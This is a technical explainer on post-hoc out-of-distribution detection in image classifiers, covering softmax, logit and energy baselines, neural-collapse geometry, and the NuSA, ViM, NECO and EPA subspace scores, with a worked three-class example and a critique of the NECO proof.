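# Detecting unfamiliar inputs by their alignment with the simplex of class means

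## Out-of-distribution detection and the geometry of collapsed features

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs to a trained model that do not come from the same distribution as its training data. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). In most of the research, an OOD input belongs to a class absent in training. The task matters for classifiers in particular because an ordinary classifier assigns one of its training labels to every input, even when none is correct. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and truck, returns one of those ten labels even for a picture of an apple.

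Wrong labels do more harm when a classifier assigns them with high confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. The paper attributes this to the softmax function, which exponentiates a classifier's raw class scores to turn them into probabilities, so that small differences between scores become large differences between probabilities. In the same experiments, though, unfamiliar inputs tended to receive lower probabilities than correctly classified ones. These probabilities can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs even when they are misleading as measures of confidence, because a detector only has to rank inputs.

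Not every unfamiliar input shows a new class. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a diagnostic network that receives images from a different scanner. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats such changes in appearance separately from new classes, since a good classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a dog as a dog. The standard form of the task, and the one that matters here, concerns new classes only. *NECO* and *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) both build detectors for this task on neural collapse, a geometric pattern that appears in the internal representations of classifiers late in training.

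### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector consists of a score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$. It accepts an input as ID if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. A post-hoc detector computes the score from a trained classifier without retraining it, so the classifier keeps its accuracy and engineers can add the detector to a system already in use. Since nobody knows in advance which unseen classes will appear, it is natural to choose $\tau$ using ID data alone, so that the detector accepts a chosen share of that data.

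Researchers compare detectors mainly by two numbers. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. For example, if three ID inputs score 9, 7 and 4 and two OOD inputs score 5 and 2, the ID input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

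FPR95 and AUROC can disagree. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compared two scores on one CIFAR-10 network and six OOD datasets. Switching from one score to the other lowered the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On a dataset of texture photographs, FPR95 improved and AUROC got worse. Much of the difference between the two scores lay near the single threshold that FPR95 uses, whereas AUROC averages over all thresholds.

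Published FPR95 values are not always comparable, because papers differ on which class is positive. Liu and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so the latter's FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. Swapping the classes changes the FPR95 but not the AUROC. Neither metric depends on how rare OOD inputs are in practice. If one input in a thousand comes from an unseen class, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs produces about fifty false alarms for each unfamiliar input.

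### Three plain baselines

Just before the softmax, a classifier with $C$ classes produces $C$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$. Three detectors use nothing else:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_c z_c, \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed MaxLogit for problems with many classes, on the grounds that the number of classes does not affect an unnormalised score. Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score. Their version also rescales the logits by a temperature, which is set to 1 here. They define energy with the opposite sign, so that familiar inputs have low energy, and use its negative as the score.

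Taking logarithms shows how the three relate:

$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) - s_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged but raises both MaxLogit and energy by 5. The MSP therefore omits any evidence in the overall level of the logits. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number received softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

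MaxLogit and energy stay close, since the energy score always lies between $s_{\text{MaxLogit}}$ and $s_{\text{MaxLogit}} + \log C$. They differ in the contribution of the other classes, which MaxLogit ignores, as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out. New detectors still often start from energy. *TriScore* (2026) keeps the formula but first subtracts each class's average logit on ID data, because some classes receive high logits whatever the input.

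### Near and far test sets

Most recent comparisons, such as the one in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), use the OpenOOD suites of Zhang and colleagues. Each suite pairs one in-distribution dataset with several out-of-distribution datasets, divided into two groups.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
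| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) distinguishes near-OOD sets, whose classes resemble the training classes without being among them, from far-OOD sets, which differ substantially in content or domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the everyday objects of CIFAR-100 are near, while handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenery (Places365) are far. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of tiny photographs, so a detector cannot separate them by image quality. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

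ImageNet-1K's thousand classes are too varied for such a division by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Near-OOD on ImageNet therefore means "hard for the detectors of 2023". Near sets give lower AUROC there partly by definition, so the lower AUROC is little evidence of visual similarity.

The AUROC figures for the three baselines, in percent, come from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (averaged over three training runs) and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

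| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| MaxLogit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |

On CIFAR-10, the baselines differ by about as much as repeated training runs of the same network do. MaxLogit and energy gain clearly, by about four points, only on the far sets of ImageNet. These gains are more modest than the 18-point drop in FPR95 that Liu and colleagues reported, partly because of the metric and partly because of the choice of test images. One of their six OOD sets was a resized version of the LSUN scene collection, which Zhang and colleagues later excluded because obvious artefacts in its images make detection trivial.

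Training with sample outliers can do better than any of these, and one such method reached 94.82% on near-OOD detection for CIFAR-10. This training requires outlier images whose classes do not overlap with the test classes, and Zhang and colleagues could not assemble such a set for ImageNet-1K. The case for post-hoc detection rests largely on practical limits like this.

### Features, means and the four regularities of neural collapse

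The logits are a simple function of a richer object. A deep classifier turns an input into a vector $h$ of length $D$, the feature, and passes it to a final linear layer, which computes one logit for each class from a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$:

$$z_c = w_c^\top h + b_c.$$

Let $h_{i,c}$ be the feature of the $i$-th training example of class $c$. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average of $h_{i,c}$ over the examples of class $c$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all training examples. A centred feature is $h - \mu_G$, and a centred class mean is $\mu_c - \mu_G$. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ is the average of $(h_{i,c} - \mu_c)(h_{i,c} - \mu_c)^\top$ over all training examples, and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ is the average of $(\mu_c - \mu_G)(\mu_c - \mu_G)^\top$ over the classes.

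Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked these quantities while training 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets with the same number of examples in each class. They kept training long after the networks stopped making errors on the training images. Four regularities emerged together in this late phase, and they named the combination neural collapse. In each formula, the arrow means convergence as training proceeds.

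- NC1, variability collapse: $\Sigma_W \to 0$. The features of a class contract onto their class mean.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex: for all classes $c \ne c'$,
$$\big|\, \|\mu_c - \mu_G\| - \|\mu_{c'} - \mu_G\| \,\big| \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c - \mu_G,\; \mu_{c'} - \mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$
The centred class means become equally long, with equal angles between them.
- NC3, self-duality: with $W$ the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors and $M$ the matrix whose columns are the centred class means,
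$$\frac{W^\top}{\|W\|_F} - \frac{M}{\|M\|_F} \to 0,$$
where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each weight vector comes to point along the centred mean of its own class.
- NC4, nearest class mean: $\arg\max_c\, (w_c^\top h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|$. The classifier picks the class whose mean lies closest to the feature.

Real networks approach this state but do not reach it. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, observe that measures of collapse typically stop falling above zero, at a value that depends on the dataset, the architecture and the training settings. The usual measure of NC1 is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse. It measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so a network cannot appear to collapse merely by shrinking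 all its features.

A more serious limit for detection is that all four regularities describe training images, while a detector scores new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 that collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images did not collapse on the test images. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that the clustering does carry over to new examples of the training classes, given enough examples of each. The two results are compatible if test features cluster around their class means without collapsing to a point, and that clustering could be enough for a detector.

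Galanti and colleagues also argue that images of entirely new classes form their own clusters when the network has trained on many classes. They see this as an advantage because it lets a network learn a new class from few examples. It is of little help for detection, because a tight cluster of unfamiliar features could lie far from the class means or among them. NC1 to NC4 do not imply where OOD features fall, so any claim about their location is a further hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

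### Why C evenly spread means fill C − 1 dimensions

The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short, which is a set of $C$ vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosine is $-1/(C-1)$. For three classes, the vectors lie in a plane at 120° to each other, and for four they point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners.

Let $u_1, \dots, u_C$ be the vectors scaled to length 1. The squared length of their sum contains $C$ terms equal to 1 and $C(C-1)$ terms equal to the pairwise cosine:

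$$\Big\| \sum_c u_c \Big\|^2 = C + C(C-1)\cdot\Big(-\frac{1}{C-1}\Big) = 0.$$

The $C$ unit vectors of the simplex sum to zero, because the squared length of their sum expands to zero when every pairwise cosine is $-1/(C-1)$. Since a squared length cannot be negative, the same expansion shows that no set of $C$ unit vectors can have all its pairwise cosines below this value. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) gives a short proof. The simplex therefore puts the closest pair of directions as far apart as possible.

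Because the vectors sum to zero, each is minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. They span exactly that many. Suppose some combination $\sum_c a_c u_c$ equals zero, and write $S = \sum_c a_c$. Taking the inner product with $u_k$ gives

$$a_k - \frac{S - a_k}{C-1} = 0, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad a_k = \frac{S}{C} \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Any linear relation among the vectors has equal coefficients, so the zero sum is the only one, and dropping any one vector leaves $C-1$ independent vectors. An exact simplex therefore needs $D \ge C-1$. Papyan and colleagues write the stricter condition $D \ge C$ because their construction first places the simplex in $C$ dimensions, though it spans only $C-1$ of them, and then rotates it into feature space.

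The class-mean subspace is the span of the centred class means, and its share of feature space varies between models. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has feature dimension $D = 512$, of which the class-mean subspace takes up 9 dimensions. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K has $D = 2048$ and a class-mean subspace of 999 dimensions. The ViT-B vision transformer has only 768 feature dimensions, too few for an exact simplex on ImageNet-1K. Face recognition is more extreme, since some training sets have more than 85,000 classes and the features have length 512. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) conjectures that in such cases the class means still spread evenly over a sphere, but the angle between them is no longer the same for every pair.

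When all classes have equally many training examples, the global mean is the average of the class means, so the centred means sum to zero and span at most $C-1$ dimensions, even without collapse. Under NC2, the centred means also have equal lengths and equal angles between them. Under NC1, the individual training features, once centred, also end up in the subspace spanned by these means.

### Means that stand at right angles

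NC2 concerns centred means. The uncentred means $\mu_c$ can make quite different angles with one another, depending on where the global mean lies. Let $r$ be the common length of the centred means, so that $\mu_c = \mu_G + r u_c$, and let $\mu_G$ be perpendicular to the class-mean subspace. Then for two different classes

$$\mu_c^\top \mu_{c'} = \|\mu_G\|^2 - \frac{r^2}{C-1}.$$

If the global mean is at the origin, the uncentred means themselves form the simplex. If $\|\mu_G\|^2 = r^2/(C-1)$, the right-hand side is zero and the uncentred means are mutually orthogonal. For example, the vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ have mean $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, whose squared length is $\tfrac13$. Subtracting this mean leaves three vectors of squared length $\tfrac23$ with pairwise cosine $-\tfrac12$. Orthogonal means need $D \ge C$, one more dimension than the simplex needs.

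In theory, classifiers without a bias term should have orthogonal class means. Tirer and colleagues describe a model that treats the features as free variables and fits them, together with the weights, to targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, under a squared loss with a penalty on large values. Unless the penalty is so strong that everything shrinks to zero, every optimal solution has orthogonal class means of equal length. Without biases, the weights and features alone must produce a logit of exactly 0 for every wrong class, and because the weights are parallel to the means, the means must be orthogonal. A bias can supply a constant part of each logit, so the global mean no longer needs to be away from the origin.

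The architecture also constrains the global mean. ResNet features are averages of non-negative numbers, so the inner product of two uncentred class means cannot be negative. Over all pairs of classes, these inner products average $\|\mu_G\|^2 - r^2/(C-1)$, whatever the direction of the global mean. The global mean must therefore be at least as long as in the orthogonal case, and an angle measured from the origin can differ greatly from one measured from $\mu_G$.

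### Three classes in three dimensions

A toy classifier small enough to check by hand has three classes, $D = 3$, and its global mean at the origin. Its class means lie along the directions

$$u_1 = (1, 0, 0), \qquad u_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, 0\big), \qquad u_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, 0\big).$$

Each pair has cosine $-\tfrac12 = -1/(C-1)$, so this is an exact simplex. The class-mean subspace is the plane where the third coordinate is zero, so a feature's third coordinate is its residual, the part outside the subspace. The weight vectors have equal lengths and point along the same three directions, and the classifier has no biases, so it predicts the class whose direction has the largest inner product with the feature.

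Three inputs produce the following features.

- Input A = (3.8, 0.3, 0.4) lies far from the origin, almost on the line through the mean of class 1 and only slightly above the plane. A new image of class 1 would plausibly land here.
- Input B = (0.5, 0.4, 1.6) lies mostly above the plane. Its shadow on the plane is short and falls between the directions of classes 1 and 2, nearer to class 1, which is the classifier's prediction.
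- Input C = (1.1, 1.7, 0) lies exactly in the plane, close to midway between the directions of classes 1 and 2 and almost opposite class 3. The classifier again predicts class 1, by a narrow margin over class 2.

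## View 1: unfamiliar inputs fall outside the span of the class means

Suppose inputs B and C of the toy classifier both come from classes absent in training. B's feature vector lies mostly outside the plane of the class means, while C's lies inside it. Ben Ammar and colleagues hold that unfamiliar inputs tend to resemble B. Their detector, NECO, measures what share of an input's feature vector lies in the subspace that the training classes occupy, and flags the input as OOD when that share is small.

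Unfamiliar inputs could plausibly have features that fall mostly outside the span of the class means. The training loss depends on a feature only through the logits, so it shapes features along the directions that separate the training classes. Images of an unseen class play no part in training, and feature space has many other directions. If a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gave an unfamiliar image a feature in a random direction, on average only 9/512 of its squared length, less than 2%, would lie in the class-mean subspace. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the share would be 999/2048, or nearly half, so the argument is weaker there. Real features are not random either, since an unseen animal shares fur and legs with the animals in the training set. The view therefore has to be tested on trained networks.

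### Scoring what the classifier ignores

The basic idea does not depend on neural collapse. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, started from a property of any linear layer. If a vector $v$ is orthogonal to every weight vector, then $Wv = 0$, and for any number $\lambda$

$$W(h + \lambda v) + b = Wh + b.$$

The vectors with this property form the null space of $W$. In the toy classifier the null space is the third axis, so changing B's third coordinate from 1.6 to 1,600 would leave the three logits the same. MSP, MaxLogit and energy therefore cannot detect such a change.

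Cook and colleagues proposed a score that can, which they named NuSA, for null space analysis:

$$s_{\text{NuSA}}(x) = \frac{\|\Pi_W h\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad \Pi_W = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W.$$

The matrix $\Pi_W$ projects a feature onto the span of the weight vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the feature and this span. It is 1 when the feature lies in the span and 0 when the feature is orthogonal to it and so has no effect on the classifier's output.

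NuSA began as a training method. Cook and colleagues sum the score over a network's fully connected layers and add it to the training loss with a weight $\lambda$. The published formula gives this term a positive sign, so minimising the loss would lower the scores of training images. But the test procedure treats images with low scores as outliers, so the term must be negative for training and testing to be consistent.

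To test the method, Cook and colleagues took features from a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted small fully connected networks to them. Each small network learned between two and nine of the ten classes, and the other classes served as outliers. The extra term hardly changed classification accuracy. With five known classes, averaged over all 252 ways of choosing them, NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but lost to three others, one of which measures the distance to the nearest training examples. A weakness of the experiment is that the WideResNet had learned from all ten classes, so its features had already adapted to the outlier classes.

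### From the null space to the principal subspace

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, brought the idea to ImageNet-1K classifiers without retraining them. They first get rid of the bias by moving the origin of feature space to

$$o = -W^{+} b,$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. At this point all the logits are zero, if such a point exists, and otherwise they are as close to zero as possible in the least-squares sense. Measured from $o$, a feature gives its logits by inner products alone, $z = W(h - o)$.

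They then replace the span of the weight vectors with the principal subspace, the $d$ directions in which the training features, measured from $o$, have the largest mean square. With 1,000 classes and 768 feature dimensions, the weight vectors can span the whole feature space. NuSA then has no null space to measure and gives every input a score of 1. The principal subspace avoids this because $d$ can be chosen freely. Wang and colleagues set $d$ to 1,000 for features with more than 1,500 dimensions and to 512 for shorter ones.

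Their simplest score, Residual, is the length of the part of the feature outside the principal subspace, $\|h^{\perp}\|$. Large values indicate OOD inputs. They tested it on BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet-1K. On photographs of textures, the best score based on logits or softmax probabilities had an AUROC of 86.92%, NuSA had 95.50%, and Residual had 97.66%. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, Residual fell to 76.76%, while the best softmax-based score reached 92.95%.

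Wang and colleagues attribute this weakness to missing class information, since the length of the residual doesn't depend on which class the input resembles. The residual lengths suggest another cause, averaging 8.16 on textures and 4.65 on iNaturalist, the smallest average of the four OOD sets. Textures lie much further from the subspace than unfamiliar species do, so the first view fits textures better.

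ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two kinds of evidence. It treats the residual as the logit of an extra class,

$$z_0 = \alpha \, \|h^{\perp}\|,$$

and chooses $\alpha$ so that on training images the average of $z_0$ equals the average MaxLogit. The softmax probability of the extra class is the OOD score. Ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by

$$\alpha \, \|h^{\perp}\| - s_{\text{energy}}(x),$$

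so ViM is the energy score with a penalty for leaving the principal subspace. Guan (2023), in *Revisit PCA based Technique for Out of Distribution Detection*, likewise fuses an energy-based score with a regularised reconstruction error from principal component analysis (PCA), the method that finds the principal directions. The unregularised error is the distance between a feature and its projection, which is again the length of the residual.

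### NC5 and the NECO score

Neither NuSA nor ViM comes with an account of why unfamiliar inputs should leave the subspace. Ben Ammar and colleagues look for one in neural collapse. They propose a fifth regularity, NC5, or ID/OOD orthogonality, to go with the four that Papyan and colleagues found. With $\mu_G^{\text{OOD}}$ for the mean feature of an OOD dataset, it states that as training proceeds

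$$\frac{\langle \mu_c, \mu_G^{\text{OOD}} \rangle}{\|\mu_c\| \, \|\mu_G^{\text{OOD}}\|} \to 0 \qquad \text{for every class } c.$$

The left-hand side is the cosine of the angle between a class mean and the mean OOD feature, so under NC5 this angle approaches 90°. The class means are uncentred, so the angle is measured at the origin. As evidence, the NECO paper reports falling cosines in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and plots the first two principal components of a vision transformer's features. In the plots, the ten classes form separate clusters, while images from SVHN, textures and ImageNet-O sit near the origin. Two components show only a small part of the feature structure, since ten class means span nine dimensions.

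If NC5 holds, projecting a typical OOD feature onto the span of the class means should leave very little of it. Let $P$ be a $D \times d$ matrix whose columns are the first $d$ principal directions of the training features, each of length 1 and all orthogonal to one another. The vector $P^\top h$ then contains the $d$ coordinates of $h$ within the principal subspace, and the NECO score is

$$s_{\text{NECO}}(x) = \frac{\|P^\top h\|}{\|h\|}.$$

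Ben Ammar and colleagues define the score with $P$ transposed, writing the numerator as $\|Ph\|$, but use the $D \times d$ form of $P$ in their proof.

1. Pass the training images through the trained network and record their features.
2. Run PCA on these features and keep the first $d$ directions as the columns of $P$.
3. For a new input, compute the feature $h$ and its coordinates $P^\top h$.
4. Divide the length of $P^\top h$ by the length of $h$, and multiply the result by MaxLogit.
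5. Accept the input as ID if the product exceeds the threshold.

The first two steps happen once. Each new input then needs a matrix multiplication that takes about as much compute as the network's final layer.

Under exact collapse with classes of equal size, the right value of $d$ is $C-1$. Every centred training feature then equals $r u_c$ for some class $c$, where $r$ is the common length of the centred means and the $u_c$ are the unit vectors of the simplex. The $u_c$ are spread evenly over all directions in their span, so the total variance $r^2$ divides equally among its $C-1$ dimensions. This gives $C-1$ eigenvalues of $r^2/(C-1)$, followed by zeros. Keeping fewer than $C-1$ directions would drop some of these equal directions arbitrarily, which shortens the projections of some classes more than others. In a real network, the eigenvalues do not drop so sharply. The NECO paper suggests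 keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance, although its published results use the best $d$ for each test set.

### NECO as a relative residual

The part of a feature inside the principal subspace, $PP^\top h$, is orthogonal to the part outside, $h^\perp = h - PP^\top h$. By Pythagoras,

$$\|h\|^2 = \|P^\top h\|^2 + \|h^\perp\|^2.$$

Dividing by $\|h\|^2$ and rearranging gives

$$s_{\text{NECO}}(x)^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{\|h^\perp\|}{\|h\|}\right)^2.$$

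NECO therefore ranks inputs in the reverse order of their relative residuals. Residual and NECO use the same evidence, but only NECO divides by the length of the feature. Two features of lengths 2 and 10, each with a residual of 1, have the same Residual score but NECO scores of 0.87 and 0.995. Doubling a feature leaves its NECO score unchanged, so the score omits any information about familiarity in the feature's length.

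NuSA has the same form as NECO but projects onto the span of the weight vectors. Under exact collapse the difference disappears when one measures features from the global mean. NC3 makes the weight vectors parallel to the centred class means, and both methods then project onto the class-mean subspace. (The NECO paper's versions of the older scores need some care. Its formula for NuSA lacks the squares under the root, and what it labels ViM is only the residual.)

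### Inputs A, B and C

In the toy classifier, the principal subspace is the plane of the class means, so $d = 2$. If the weight vectors have length 1, the three inputs have the following scores.

| Input | Length in the plane | Residual | NECO | MaxLogit | NECO × MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.81 | 0.40 | 0.995 | 3.80 | 3.78 |
| B | 0.64 | 1.60 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| C | 2.02 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

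NECO separates A from B by a wide margin, because A makes an angle of 6° with the plane and B an angle of 68°. But C receives the highest possible score, slightly above that of the familiar input A, even though C lies close to the boundary between classes 1 and 2, far from where training features of either class gather. The score depends only on a feature's angle with the plane, not on its direction within the plane, so every feature in the plane scores 1, including one that points directly away from a class mean.

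Multiplying by MaxLogit changes the result for C. C's largest logit is 1.1 and A's is 3.8, so the product ranks C well below A. This separation comes from MaxLogit, which would have distinguished the two by itself.

Ben Ammar and colleagues give other reasons for multiplying by MaxLogit. They argue that the last-layer representation of a vision transformer is not straightforwardly a feature, and that the projected length needs calibrating. They add that MaxLogit brings class information into the score and helps when the feature dimension is smaller than the number of classes. However, adding the same constant to every logit changes the products and can reorder the inputs, even though it changes no prediction. If the largest logit is negative, a higher NECO score also makes the product lower.

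### The theorem and its proof

Ben Ammar and colleagues support the score with a theorem. If a network satisfies NC1, NC2 and NC5, then there is a dimension $d$, much smaller than $D$, for which the mean OOD feature has a NECO score of 0, while ID inputs with non-zero features have non-zero scores. Because the result for OOD data covers only the mean feature, the theorem does not constrain the scores of individual OOD inputs.

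The published proof rests on a lemma that PCA projection preserves orthogonality. Given two orthogonal vectors $a$ and $a'$, the argument runs

$$(P^\top a)^\top (P^\top a') = a^\top P P^\top a' = a^\top a' = 0.$$

The middle step assumes $PP^\top = I$, which is false whenever $d < D$. The columns of $P$ are orthonormal, so $P^\top P$ is the $d \times d$ identity, but $PP^\top$ has rank $d$ and cannot be the $D \times D$ identity. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are orthogonal, but their projections onto the first axis are both 1, so the inner product of the projections is 1. The assumption would also undermine the theorem, because projection would never shorten a feature and every input would have a NECO score of 1.

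Another mistake in the proof is the claim that NC1 and NC2 make the class means an orthogonal basis. The centred means of a simplex sum to zero, so they cannot be linearly independent. The uncentred means are orthogonal only for certain positions of the global mean, which NC1 and NC2 do not guarantee.

Both errors can be repaired with one elementary fact, which is that a vector orthogonal to several others is orthogonal to all their linear combinations. Write $m$ for the mean OOD feature and assume NC5 in its limiting form, $m^\top \mu_c = 0$ for every $c$. The global mean is a weighted average of the class means, so $m^\top \mu_G = 0$ as well. Subtracting gives

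$$m^\top (\mu_c - \mu_G) = 0 \qquad \text{for every } c,$$

so $m$ is orthogonal to the whole class-mean subspace. Under NC1 the training features coincide with their class means, and PCA on the centred features with $d = C-1$ recovers exactly this subspace. Hence $P^\top m = 0$, and $m$ has a score of 0 as long as it is not itself the zero vector. The dimension matters here. With a larger $d$, PCA has to fill the remaining columns of $P$ from directions with no variance, and nothing prevents one of them from pointing along $m$.

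The repaired theorem is correct but adds little to NC5. It uses NC2 only to ensure that the subspace has $C-1$ dimensions, and it would hold equally well for collapsed class means in any other arrangement, with $d$ equal to the dimension of their span. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the mean OOD feature is orthogonal to the class means, which the theorem translates into a statement about the score.

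### How close to 90° is close enough

Trained networks satisfy NC5 only approximately, and the theorem gives no indication of how large a deviation it can tolerate. The simplex makes this easy to work out. By symmetry, the matrix $\sum_c u_c u_c^\top$ stretches every direction in the class-mean subspace by the same factor. Its trace is $C$, spread over $C-1$ dimensions, so the factor is $C/(C-1)$. If $h$ is a feature measured from the global mean and $d = C-1$, then

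$$s_{\text{NECO}}(x)^2 = \frac{C-1}{C} \sum_c \cos^2(h, u_c).$$

NECO therefore sums the squared cosines between the feature and all the class means. Input B has cosines of 0.29, 0.06 and −0.35 with the three class means. Two thirds of the sum of their squares is 0.138, and its square root is 0.37, which matches the table.

If every cosine has the same absolute value $\varepsilon$, the score is $\varepsilon\sqrt{C-1}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the score is 0.09 with ten classes, so the feature lies almost entirely outside the subspace, but 0.95 with 1,000 classes, so the feature lies almost entirely inside. An average absolute cosine of 0.03 therefore supports the first view for a CIFAR-10 classifier but contradicts it for an exactly collapsed ImageNet-1K classifier. With 1,000 classes, no vector can have an average absolute cosine above 0.032 with the centred means of a simplex, so small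 cosines alone are weak evidence for NC5 when there are many classes.

For individual inputs, Ben Ammar and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that OOD features gather in a loose cluster that behaves like one more class, at equal angles to the other clusters and orthogonal to the simplex. Both conditions can hold if the angles are measured from different points, even though the vectors of a simplex are never orthogonal to one another. Subtracting the common mean from any $C+1$ mutually orthogonal vectors of equal length turns them into a simplex. An OOD mean could therefore be orthogonal to the class means when measured from the origin and still belong to a larger simplex when measured from the joint mean.

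### The choice of origin

The formulas in the NECO paper use raw features, without subtracting the global mean. The paper's pseudo-code applies a fitted PCA to the features and divides the length of the result by the length of the raw feature, but does not specify whether the PCA step subtracts the training mean, as many standard implementations do. If it does, the numerator and denominator are measured from different origins, so the relation between NECO and the relative residual no longer holds, and the ratio can exceed 1.

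Whether the score centres the features affects which inputs it detects. Suppose that the toy network adds 2 to the third coordinate of every feature, which moves the global mean from the origin to $(0,0,2)$. The logits stay the same, since the third axis lies in the null space. Suppose also that PCA subtracts the mean, and so still finds the plane, but that the score uses raw features. A, B and C now score 0.85, 0.18 and 0.71. C drops below A because it extends less far within the plane, so the constant offset makes up a larger share of its length. Without centring, NECO can therefore partly recover the information about length that normalisation removes, but this effect comes from the offset and is unrelated to orthogonality.

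### EPA: the same angle with a stated origin

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, arrived at almost the same quantity while reasoning from neural collapse, and they specify the origin. Like Wang and colleagues, they measure every feature from $o = -W^{+}b$, both when fitting the principal subspace and when scoring. Their argument for this point begins with the logits, which one can write as

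$$z_c = w_c^\top (h - \mu_G) + w_c^\top (\mu_G - o).$$

Under collapse, the centred class means have equal lengths and the weight vectors point along them, so the class with the nearest mean has the largest first term. NC4 requires the classifier to choose that class, so the last term must be the same for all classes. Therefore $\mu_G - o$ is orthogonal to every difference between two weight vectors, and hence to the class-mean subspace.

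EPA stands for entropy-enhanced principal angle. The principal angle is the angle between the shifted feature and the principal subspace,

$$\theta(x) = \arccos \frac{\|P^\top (h - o)\|}{\|h - o\|},$$

where the columns of $P$ now come from training features measured from $o$. Its cosine is the NECO score of the shifted feature, before multiplication by MaxLogit. The class information comes from the entropy of the softmax probabilities $p_c$,

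$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

which is 0 when the classifier puts all its probability on one class and reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when all classes are equally likely. The full score is

$$\text{EPA}(x) = \beta\,\theta(x) + H(x), \qquad \beta = \frac{\max H}{\min \theta},$$

with the maximum and minimum taken over a sample of training images. High values indicate OOD.

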